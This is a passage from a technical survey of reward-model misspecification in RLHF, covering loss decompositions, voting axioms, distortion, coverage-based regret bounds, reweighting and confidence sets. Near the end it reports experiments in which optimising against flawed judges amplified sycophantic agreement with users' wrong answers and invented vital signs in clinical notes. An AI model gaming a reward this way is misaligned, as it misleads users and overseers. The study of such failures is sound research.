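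The embedding loss comes from merging responses in the embedding, and it doesn't depend on the reward. The agreement cost is the remaining loss, which arises because the averaged rates $\tilde p$ may not fit any reward. A finer embedding averages over fewer pairs, so it cannot increase the embedding loss. It can increase the agreement cost, because responses that used to share a score may form a cycle.

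| What the reward model sees | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First number only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both numbers | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With only the first number, $b$ loses to $a$ two thirds of the time and beats $c$ two thirds of the time, so $\tilde p$ is one half and a constant reward fits it perfectly. Adding the second number moves all of the loss from one column to the other.

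### The best achievable loss cannot rise

The total in the table stays the same, and in general it can't rise. If the finer embedding determines the coarser one, every reward that was available before is still available, so the lowest loss can't increase for a fixed comparison distribution.

Dong and colleagues assume this kind of nesting but conclude that "both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal". If the model is fitted exactly, the largest representation can't be suboptimal. They argue from a lower bound on each of the two parts of the loss. As the representation grows, one bound falls and the other rises, but their sum can have a different shape from the loss. Under their sampling scheme, which sometimes draws the same response twice, the bounds for the cycle add up to 0.037 when the model's input is the first number and 0.012 when it is both numbers. The lowest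 achievable loss is 0.038 in both cases.

The theorem also covers only rewards whose prediction for each pair is no further from 50% than $\tilde p$. The paper calls this condition mild, but it can exclude the best fit. Suppose $a$ and $b$ tie, $a$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 60% of the time. If the embedding merges $a$ and $b$, the lowest excess loss is 0.042 per comparison. Without the condition, separating them lowers it to 0.031. With the condition, separating them forces $a$ and $b$ to have equal rewards and caps both predictions against $c$ at 60%, so the lowest excess loss rises to 0.075. The loss rises because the condition becomes stricter when the embedding separates $a$ and $b$.

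A finer embedding does not always raise the agreement cost, either. Suppose a true reward does exist, and the embedding merges two responses whose rewards are 3 and −3. The merged response wins 50% of the time against a response whose reward is 0 and 45% of the time against one whose reward is 1. A single score for it would then imply that the response with reward 0 also beats the one with reward 1 in 45% of comparisons, but it actually wins only 27%. Scoring the two merged responses separately removes the conflict, just as accounting for age removed the apparent cycle among the three tennis players.

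Dong and colleagues extend the split to DPO, where it holds for the same reason. Their lower bound for DPO multiplies the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$ by 8, but the correct factor is 2. For the cycle seen through the first number, their bound would imply a loss of at least 0.148.

### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment in which several types of annotator shared part of a ranking but had cyclic differences, plus individual noise. They assigned each item a binary code and gave the reward model only the first $d$ digits, so the embeddings were nested. They also used three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). The embeddings for these datasets came from two pretrained sentence encoders.

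As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in the synthetic data and all three real datasets. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on the synthetic data, Jester and Sushi. The paper says only that this may also be true for MT-Bench.

The lowest achievable loss can't rise as nested embeddings gain dimensions, so the rise in the total at high dimensions must have another cause. The reward model's losses come from fitting one score per group of identical codes by gradient descent with a shrinking step size. With more groups, each score affects fewer pairs and converges more slowly, so incomplete fitting is a likely cause. Starting each finer fit from the coarser solution would test this, because the loss would then start no higher than the coarser fit's final loss. The DPO curves come from averaging a fixed policy's implicit rewards within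 each group, with no fitting at each dimension. They therefore describe one policy's errors and don't show which dimension is best for training.

A smaller embedding can still be the better choice when data are scarce, but for a different reason, the capacity term. The choice of embedding can also matter when the comparison distribution changes. In another synthetic experiment, they alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and shifting the responses towards high-reward ones, and the total loss rose. They present this as a limit on training the embedding and the reward jointly, but the result is about repeatedly changing the data. On a fixed dataset, joint training directly minimises the sum of the two terms.

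### Linear rewards as a voting rule

When no true reward exists, we need another standard for judging the fitted reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) take one from voting theory in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They treat annotators as voters and responses as candidates, and assume that the annotators' rewards and the learned reward are all linear in the same features. In their model, annotators always choose the response they prefer, so the data record the order of their preferences but not the strength.

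Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, is the weakest standard they consider. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the learned reward should score it higher. Maximum likelihood meets this standard when each response has its own free score and every pair is compared equally often, because the fit then orders responses by how many comparisons they win. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats each third response at least as often as $b$ does and also beats $b$, so $a$ scores higher.

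Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted with the log loss, or with any of a broad family of other convex losses, can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers it. A small version of their construction has four responses with features $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$, $c=(0,0)$ and $c'=(-0.01,\,0.005)$. Two thirds of annotators weight the features by $(1,3)$ and rank the responses $a, b, c', c$. The other third use $(-1,0)$ and rank them $c', c, b, a$. The two groups agree only in preferring $c'$ to $c$. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best linear fit has weights of about $(0.34,\,0.19)$, which puts $c'$ below $c$ by 0.0024.

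The published proof gives the larger group weights of $(1,1)$, which would make that group prefer $c$. The example here gives the second feature more weight, which fixes the proof.

The violation is tiny. If $c'$ is ten times further from $c$, at $(-0.1,\,0.05)$, the weights become about $(0.17,\,0.48)$ and the fit ranks the pair correctly. The proof relies on a unanimous pair with almost identical features, so a KL-penalised policy would give the two responses similar probabilities relative to the reference. The theorem shows that maximum likelihood can reverse a unanimous preference, but not that the reversal harms annotators much.

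*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the mechanism with a single annotator and a limit on the length of the weight vector. An annotator with weights $(0.5,\,1)$ scores $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.1,\,0.1)$ at 0.5, 0 and 0.05. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the lowest loss is at about $(0.998,\,0.055)$, which gives scores of 0.998, 0 and −0.094 and so reverses the order of $b$ and $c$.

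Weights in the annotator's own direction would rank all three correctly, but their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights. Both comparisons that involve $a$ have large feature differences along the first axis, so using the limited weight length there reduces the loss on both. Ranking $c$ above $b$ would reduce the loss only slightly, because their features are so close. With several annotators, no explicit limit on length is needed. When people disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss, which keeps the weights finite.

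### Richer classes and balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy then show that a more flexible reward does not necessarily restore unanimity. Polynomials of any fixed degree $D$ can fail in the same way with three annotators, two features and $D(D+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

In the construction, the annotators disagree about every pair except one, whose two members have nearly the same features. The other responses are placed where the negative of the sum of the two features equals the best free scores, and there are enough of them that no other polynomial of degree $D$ equals those scores at every point. Each annotator likes at least one feature and dislikes neither, so they all prefer the member of the close pair with more of both, but the polynomial gives that member the lower score.

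They prove a similar result for networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2. The number of responses grows with the cube of the width. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size can fail too.

The proof fixes the reward class first and then builds a set of responses too large for that class to score each one independently. For any finite set of responses with distinct features, a polynomial of high enough degree can score each response independently, and unanimity then holds on that set if annotators compare all pairs equally often. A richer class therefore helps with a given dataset, but no fixed class guarantees unanimity on every dataset.

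Changing the data can also restore unanimity without enlarging the class. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that nobody compared, under three conditions:

- The feature differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often.
- All the differences have the same length, or lengths that vary independently of direction and annotator.
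- At least two annotators have different directions of preference.

With such symmetric data, an annotator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the annotator's own weight vector. If the fit got a unanimous direction wrong, turning the fitted vector towards that direction at constant length would bring it closer to every annotator's vector and lower every annotator's loss, so the fit couldn't have been optimal.

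Even if the directions of the feature differences are uniform, unanimity can fail when their lengths vary with direction, because longer differences get more influence. The lengths are easy to equalise by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is much harder, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and real responses are unlikely to differ equally in all of them. The theorem also assumes a continuum of comparisons, and the paper leaves open how many would be enough in practice.

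Even with ideal data, a linear reward may not follow the majority on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of annotators share one direction of preference and 49% another, a strict majority rule has to adopt the first entirely, although a compromise might serve people better.

### Counting violations directly

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without breaking a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. Checking whether a response can go in a position requires solving a linear program. The rule also assumes that each annotator's ranking can be reproduced by some linear reward.

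*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) drops that assumption. It adds a slack $\epsilon_c$ to the score of each response $c$, so that the response's reward is $\theta^\top\phi(c)+\epsilon_c$. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack for which the reward respects every unanimous and majority preference by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first removes enough of them to break the cycles, but keeps every unanimous preference.

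Slack is defined only for responses in the data, so only the linear part can score new ones. The second program therefore also penalizes $\theta$ for each comparison in which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. The penalty grows with the shortfall, because counting violations exactly would require a much harder integer program. The guarantee of unanimity applies to the reward with slack, and for the linear part alone the penalty is only meant to make violations rare.

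They also give an exact test of whether any linear reward can satisfy all the constraints. One can unless there are non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the feature differences (preferred response minus the other) is zero. In the earlier problem with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples, preferring one example to none gives a difference of +1, and preferring one to two gives −1. With equal weights these sum to zero, so no linear reward satisfies both preferences.

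Nasipuri and colleagues ran a test on real preferences, using a dataset of group deliberations in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each question. They sampled 500 questions at a time and represented each statement by 768 numbers. The table gives the share of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
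| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack plus charge for shortfalls | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |

These are violations on the same rankings that the methods fitted. With 768 weights and three independent gaps for each of 500 questions, a method that directly optimises the order of pairs has a lot of flexibility to fit them. Violations on new questions would better show whether the reward generalises. The comparison also favours the linear programs because they target the majority's preference, whereas Bradley-Terry fits the size of the majority.

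### When a perfect fit says little about average benefit

Respecting unanimous preferences is a weak requirement. A more ambitious standard is the average utility people get from the policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\tau(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\tau$ sets how decisively people choose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of its policy, given unlimited data. Every response has its own reward score, so the reward class is as large as possible.

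If each person gives one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\tau}}{1-e^{-\tau}}.$$

The reason is that the sigmoid flattens. Suppose a small share $s$ of people give response $a$ a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives $a$ a utility of 0 and the others a small utility $h$. We can choose $s$ so that $a$ ties with each of the others:

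$$s\big[\sigma(\tau)-\tfrac12\big] = (1-s)\big[\sigma(\tau h)-\tfrac12\big] \approx (1-s)\,\frac{\tau h}{4}.$$

The average utility of $a$ is $s$ and that of every other response is $(1-s)h$, so their ratio is $\tau/4$ divided by $\sigma(\tau)-\tfrac12$, which equals the bound. With $\tau=5$ and $h=0.01$, the minority is 2.5% of people, and $a$ is 2.5 times as good on average as any alternative. Every pair splits 50–50, so a constant reward fits the data with no excess loss, and no method can identify $a$ from them.

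Reward learning can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, and at least about $\tau$ when $\tau$ is large.

| Decisiveness $\tau$ | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially in $\tau$. DPO has the same distortion in the paper's setting because the policy can take any form. In the paper's example, one person in a thousand assigns a utility of 1 to response $b$ and 0 to responses $a$ and $c$. Everyone else assigns 1 to $c$, $1/\tau$ to $a$ and 0 to $b$. With $\tau=10$, the average utility is about 0.1 for $a$ and 0.001 for $b$.

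Now suppose the comparisons contain $c$ 30,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Almost all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ then comes from comparisons with $c$, which both nearly always lose. Because the minority likes $b$ so much, $b$ wins 0.10% of these comparisons and $a$ wins 0.06%, so the best fit scores $b$ higher. If the reference policy splits its probability between $a$ and $b$ and almost never produces $c$, the trained policy moves to $b$ and gives people about a hundredth of the average utility they could have had.

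The mismatch in this example has to be extreme. The policy puts 99% of its probability on $b$ only if the reference policy produces $c$ with probability below $10^{-30}$. Otherwise the policy would use part of its KL allowance on $c$, which is better for almost everyone. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the scalar reward, attains the lower bound on distortion for any comparison distribution.

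The lower bound assumes that a method can't tell people apart. Several comparisons from each person, or other information about them, could reveal who belongs to the minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on which known groups a user belongs to. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same policy.

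## Optimising a policy beyond the data

Suppose again that the annotators share one true reward $r^*$, but the reward class does not contain it. The fitted reward $\hat r$ can still be accurate on average over the responses in the data. Training then moves the policy towards responses that have high fitted rewards but may be rare in the data.

### From reward error to regret

Let $\nu(a\mid x)$ be the share of response $a$ among the data's responses to prompt $x$, and let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest value of $\pi(a\mid x)/\nu(a\mid x)$. Weighting each response by this ratio turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's responses:

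$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^2] = \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\frac{\pi}{\nu}\,e^2\Big] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^2].$$

The average error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, so the policy's value estimated with $\hat r$ is wrong by at most $\sqrt C$ times the root-mean-square error on the data. If that error is 0.1 and $C=25$, the mean-square error can grow from 0.01 on the data to 0.25 under the policy, and the estimated value can be wrong by 0.5.

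If $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ maximises $r^*$, the regret is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]$, because $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a fitted value as $\pi^*$. If the coverage coefficient $C$ holds for both policies, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this difference by $\sqrt{2C}$ times the root-mean-square error in rewards. Constants added per prompt cancel in the difference, so $e$ can be taken to have mean zero under $\nu$ for each prompt. If each recorded pair consists of two independent draws from $\nu$, the root-mean-square error in reward gaps is then $\sqrt2$ times the error in rewards, so the regret is at most $\sqrt C$ times the root-mean-square error in reward gaps.

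With an error of 0.1 in rewards and $C=25$, the bound on regret is 0.71, and an example almost reaches it. Suppose 4% of the responses in the data have a true reward of 0.86 and a fitted reward of 0.51, another 4% have a true reward of 0.17 and a fitted reward of 0.52, and the rest have both rewards equal to 0.5. The root-mean-square error is 0.099. The policy with the highest fitted reward produces only responses from the second group, and its regret is 0.69.

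Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the bound on the value error using the average of $\pi/\nu$ over the policy's responses instead of the maximum, which can be much larger. If a policy gives one response 1% of the time, which is 25 times as often as it appears in the data, the average ratio is about 1.2 and the error grows by at most 11% instead of fivefold. They also split their coefficient into one factor for a change in prompts and another for a change in policy, which shows that a policy close to the reference can still have poor coverage if users ask different questions from those in the data.

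### How the KL penalty limits coverage

In the formula that DPO starts from, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ is at least 1. The multiplier is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. If the data come from the reference policy, this bound also limits $C$.

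The penalty helps in a second way if we subtract it from the reward before computing regret. The net value is flat near its maximum, so a small reward error lowers it only by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that the net regret is at most $\frac{C}{2\beta}$ times the variance of the error, where $C$ must also cover the optimal policies for all rewards between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. The limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ applies to those policies too.

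The table gives both bounds for an error of 0.1. The last column shows how much a strong penalty limits improvement when the reward is known exactly. It gives the share of good responses from the best policy, assuming that 4% of the reference policy's responses have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0.

| $\beta$ | Largest ratio | Bound on value error | Bound on net regret | Good responses |
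|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.074 | 24% |
| 0.31 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 15 | 1,101 | 99.9% |

Bounds above 1 are useless here, since no policy can lose more than 1. So the penalty by itself guarantees nothing at $\beta=0.1$ and allows little improvement at $\beta=1$. The largest ratio is a worst case, however, which a policy reaches only on a very rare response that scores 1 while almost everything else scores 0. A response that makes up 4% of the reference policy's output can become at most 25 times as common. But rewards fitted to comparisons often span more than one unit. With a range of 3, the limit on the ratio is $e^{3/\beta}$, or 20 at $\beta=1$.

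### What more comparisons can't remove

The mean-square error of a fitted reward has an approximation part and a capacity part, and $C$ multiplies both. Suppose the approximation part is 0.01 and the capacity part is $1{,}000/n$, which corresponds to 1,000 parameters if we ignore constants. With $C=25$, the bound on the value error is 0.71 at 100,000 comparisons and 0.50 at 10 million, and more comparisons can't bring it below 0.50. More data from the same source help identify the member of the class that fits that source best, but they don't reduce that member's approximation error.

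The class may still contain a better member than the one the algorithm chooses. As before, acting on the member uniformly closest to $r^*$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in reward, however far the policy moves from the data. So the factor of $\sqrt C$ comes partly from how the algorithm chooses among the members of the class.

### Why least squares multiplies the error

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for ordinary regression. A learner fits a function to noisy numerical outcomes from one distribution of inputs, and an adversary then evaluates it on another, which may contain any input up to $C$ times as often. The class has $N$ members, one of them within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere. They show that the mean-square error of least squares on the new distribution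 is at most of order

$$C\varepsilon^2 + \frac{C\log N}{n},$$

and that the first term can't be improved for least squares.

Their example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=25$, compares two candidates. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability for every input, so the correct prediction is always 0.5. The first candidate always predicts 0.6. The second predicts 0.5 for 96% of inputs and 0.99 for the other 4%. Their mean-square errors relative to 0.5 are 0.0100 and 0.0096. Least squares minimises average error, so with unlimited data it chooses the second, despite its large error on 4% of inputs. If the new distribution contains only that 4%, the second candidate's mean-square error rises to 0.24, while the first's stays at 0.01.

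Some amplification is unavoidable for any method that must choose from the class, because a class that is close to the truth only in mean square on the original data may contain nothing better than the second candidate. In decision problems with many steps, the amplification also depends on how we measure coverage. Amortila and colleagues remove the factor $\sqrt C$ from the approximation term in the regret when $C$ limits how much more often a policy visits any situation than the data do. Earlier lower bounds show that the factor must remain if $C$ only limits how much the class's errors can grow from the data to a new policy.

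Other standard methods don't solve the problem. Mixing the two candidates in the proportion that minimises the squared error gives equal weights, and the mean-square error on the 4% is still about 0.09. Minimising the largest deviation from any recorded outcome fails when outcomes are noisy. If an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, this method selects a constant prediction of 0.5 over the correct 0.25, because 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the outcome.

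### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues' remedy compares every candidate $f$ with every other candidate $g$, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$. It chooses

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

In the example, $\tau$ would be $3\varepsilon=0.3$. The candidates differ by only 0.1 on 96% of inputs, which is less than $\tau$, so the method no longer counts those inputs. On the other 4% they differ by 0.39 and the first candidate fits much better, so the method chooses it.

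The general argument is similar. Let $\bar f$ be the candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Wherever another candidate differs from $\bar f$ by at least $2\varepsilon$, it is at least $\varepsilon$ from the truth, so $\bar f$ fits at least as well there. No rival can therefore beat $\bar f$ by more than sampling error, and the method rejects any candidate that does clearly worse than $\bar f$ where they disagree. Where the chosen candidate and $\bar f$ agree to within $3\varepsilon$, the chosen candidate is within $4\varepsilon$ of the truth. The resulting mean-square error on any new distribution is at most

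$$17\varepsilon^2 + O\Big(\frac{C\log N}{n}\Big).$$

Poor coverage still increases the number of observations needed, but it no longer multiplies the error that remains. Because of the constant 17, the guarantee is clearly better than that of least squares only when $C$ is well above 17. A variant of the method chooses $\tau$ from the data, so the learner doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. The main obstacle is computation, because the objective is neither smooth nor convex and Amortila and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for it. They also report no experiments.

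### The same problem with comparisons

A candidate reward that is 0.1 too high everywhere makes no error on comparisons, so the example needs a small change. Suppose 4% of responses have a true reward of −0.45 and the rest have a true reward of 0. The first candidate is 0.1 too high on a random half of all responses and 0.1 too low on the other half. The second is correct except on the 4%, which it scores at 0.05. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the excess log-loss is 0.0025 for the first candidate and 0.0023 for the second, so maximum likelihood selects the second. The policy that maximises the second candidate produces only the worst responses and has a regret of 0.45, while the policy that maximises the first has no regret.

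Disagreement-based regression already covers comparisons if we treat each choice as an outcome of 0 or 1 and use squared loss on the predicted probability. A uniform reward error of $\varepsilon$ changes a gap by at most $2\varepsilon$ and a probability by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, converting the guarantee from probabilities back to gaps bounds the regret by about $10.5\varepsilon$ with unlimited data, regardless of coverage. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the bound is 0.21, compared with 0.04 for the uniformly closest reward. The capacity term gets worse because the regret depends on pairs with one response from each policy, and such a pair can be up to $C^2$ times as common under the policies as in the data.

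Keeping the log loss would require a new proof. With squared loss, the prediction closer to the true probability always has the lower expected loss, but this isn't always so with log loss. If the true probability is 0.9, predicting 0.99 has almost four times the excess loss of predicting 0.8, although 0.99 is slightly closer. The threshold would have to allow for pairs in which one option is strongly preferred. Amortila and colleagues leave other losses to future work.

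### Low error on the data, high regret

Poor coverage can cause high regret even when the reward class is as large as possible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls low error on the data combined with high regret an error-regret mismatch. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with mean absolute error within some tolerance leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit. It measures error and regret as shares of their possible range.

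Any distribution that includes every response is safe for a small enough tolerance, but the required tolerance is proportional to the frequency of the rarest response. For a single prompt, the sufficient condition is

$$\text{tolerance} < \frac{\text{frequency of the rarest response}\times\text{regret limit}}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the rarest response makes up a millionth of the data and the regret limit is 0.1, the tolerance must be below 0.00000007. This condition is tight up to the factor of $\sqrt2$. Even with unlimited data, a restricted reward class may be unable to reach such a tolerance.

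If we fix the tolerance first, a distribution is unsafe whenever the responses of some bad policy make up a smaller share of the data than the tolerance. A reward model can then give all those responses the top score and still keep its error within the tolerance. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose training data contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. With a tolerance of 1% and 100 bad policies that share no responses, every distribution is unsafe, since the responses of at least one of those policies make up no more than 1% of the data.

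They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, but gives at least one bad response to each prompt a low enough probability, a reward model can predict choices almost perfectly and still lead to high regret. Their reward models can give arbitrarily high scores, so the limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ doesn't apply. At $\beta=1$, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion makes up half the output only if its fitted reward exceeds the others by about 20.7. Clipping fitted rewards to between 0 and 1 would keep its probability below three in a billion. At $\beta=0.05$, the response could still reach 33% with clipping.

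These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. A small reward class may even exclude the harmful model, since a linear score can't single out answers with cat emojis unless one of its features does.

Experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues show that optimisation does amplify rare errors. In one, a language model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and it chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. When they computed the exact KL-penalised optimum at $\beta=0.25$ for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, the error rate rose to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those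 answers were correct. When the 256 answers were instead sampled from a distribution designed to minimise the worst-case coverage coefficient, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

The other experiment used a judge of clinical notes that overrated invented vital signs. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight notes with reference scores, and the note writer was then trained against the new judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original writer, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the designed distribution. The reference scores came from another language model rather than from physicians. In both experiments the errors came from a judge's instructions rather than from a restricted reward class, but the effect of coverage is the same.

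### Reweighting comparisons towards the current policy

Amortila and colleagues assume that nobody knows the new distribution in advance. In RLHF the developer can compute the current policy's probability for every recorded response, which makes importance weighting possible. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model during policy training. They multiply the loss on each recorded pair by

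$$w(x,a,b)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the one that generated the data. Since a misspecified fit depends on which pairs annotators compare, the refitted reward approaches the class member that best predicts choices between the current policy's responses. The method needs no new labels. Its error bound is proportional to the largest weight, which can be as large as $C^2$.

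In the problem with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples, where the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, reweighting can bring the policy close to the highest mean reward it can reach. Suppose the policy starts out uniform, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an extra example by $e^{\theta/\beta}$. If the rounds are short, $\theta$ shrinks to zero as the policy approaches probabilities of 9%, 25% and 66%. The mean reward is then 1.154, and no policy of this form can exceed 1.155. Long rounds can overshoot. At $\beta=0.1$, the first round puts 99% of the probability on using two examples. Almost all the reweighted comparisons are then between one example and two, so $\theta$ becomes −0.92 and the next round puts 99% on using none.

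Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a two-dimensional problem, using a reward model with only four hidden units. The usual method, which fits the reward once, stopped improving early, while three rounds of reweighting came close to the optimum. For language models, they used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained smaller reward models on about 278,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference responses, as judged by the gold model.

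| Model and task | Before policy training | One reward fit | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The win rate of the 1-billion-parameter summariser rose from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgements.

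Reweighting probably explains only part of these gains. Each round also penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original, which lets the policy move further. In a test with one random seed, the usual method won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly uniform. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no final weight exceeded 1.0023. A pair whose probability had fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ still had a weight of 0.90. Increasing the exponent to as much as 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training a fresh reward model, whose accidental errors differ from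 those the policy has already learned to exploit. Refitting the reward model with equal weights and the same penalty and number of rounds would test this.

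## Confidence sets that exclude the true reward

Confidence-set methods keep every reward in the class that the comparisons have not ruled out and consider all of them when choosing a policy, whereas refitting still leaves a single reward to maximise. Keeping this set protects against sampling error, but the guarantees assume that it contains the true reward.

### Building the set

Let $L(r)$ be the log-likelihood of all $n$ recorded choices under the reward $r$, and let $\hat r$ be the member of the class $\mathcal F$ with the highest likelihood. The likelihood confidence set is

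$$\mathcal R=\{r\in\mathcal F:\ L(r)\ge L(\hat r)-\gamma\}.$$

The radius $\gamma$ has to be large enough that bad luck in the sample rarely removes the true reward. For a class of $N$ candidates, the earlier argument from Markov's inequality applies, this time to the likelihood ratio between a candidate and $r^*$, whose expected value is 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(r)-L(r^*)\le\log(N/\delta)\quad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal F.$$

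The radius is therefore $\gamma=\log(N/\delta)$. With 100 candidates and a failure probability of 5%, it is $\log 2{,}000$, or about 7.6, so the set keeps every candidate under which the data are at least 1/2,000 as probable as under $\hat r$. The radius stays the same as $n$ grows, but each informative comparison lowers the likelihood of a badly fitting candidate relative to that of $\hat r$, so the set shrinks.

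*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction for infinite classes, with a radius proportional to the logarithm of the bracketing number divided by $\delta$. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses a covering number. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) avoids counting candidates by comparing every candidate with a sequence of estimates, each fitted only to earlier data. All three papers assume that the class contains the truth.

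### Pessimism and optimism

Zhan and colleagues' method is pessimistic in the same way as Zhu and colleagues' method for linear scores. It chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big).$$

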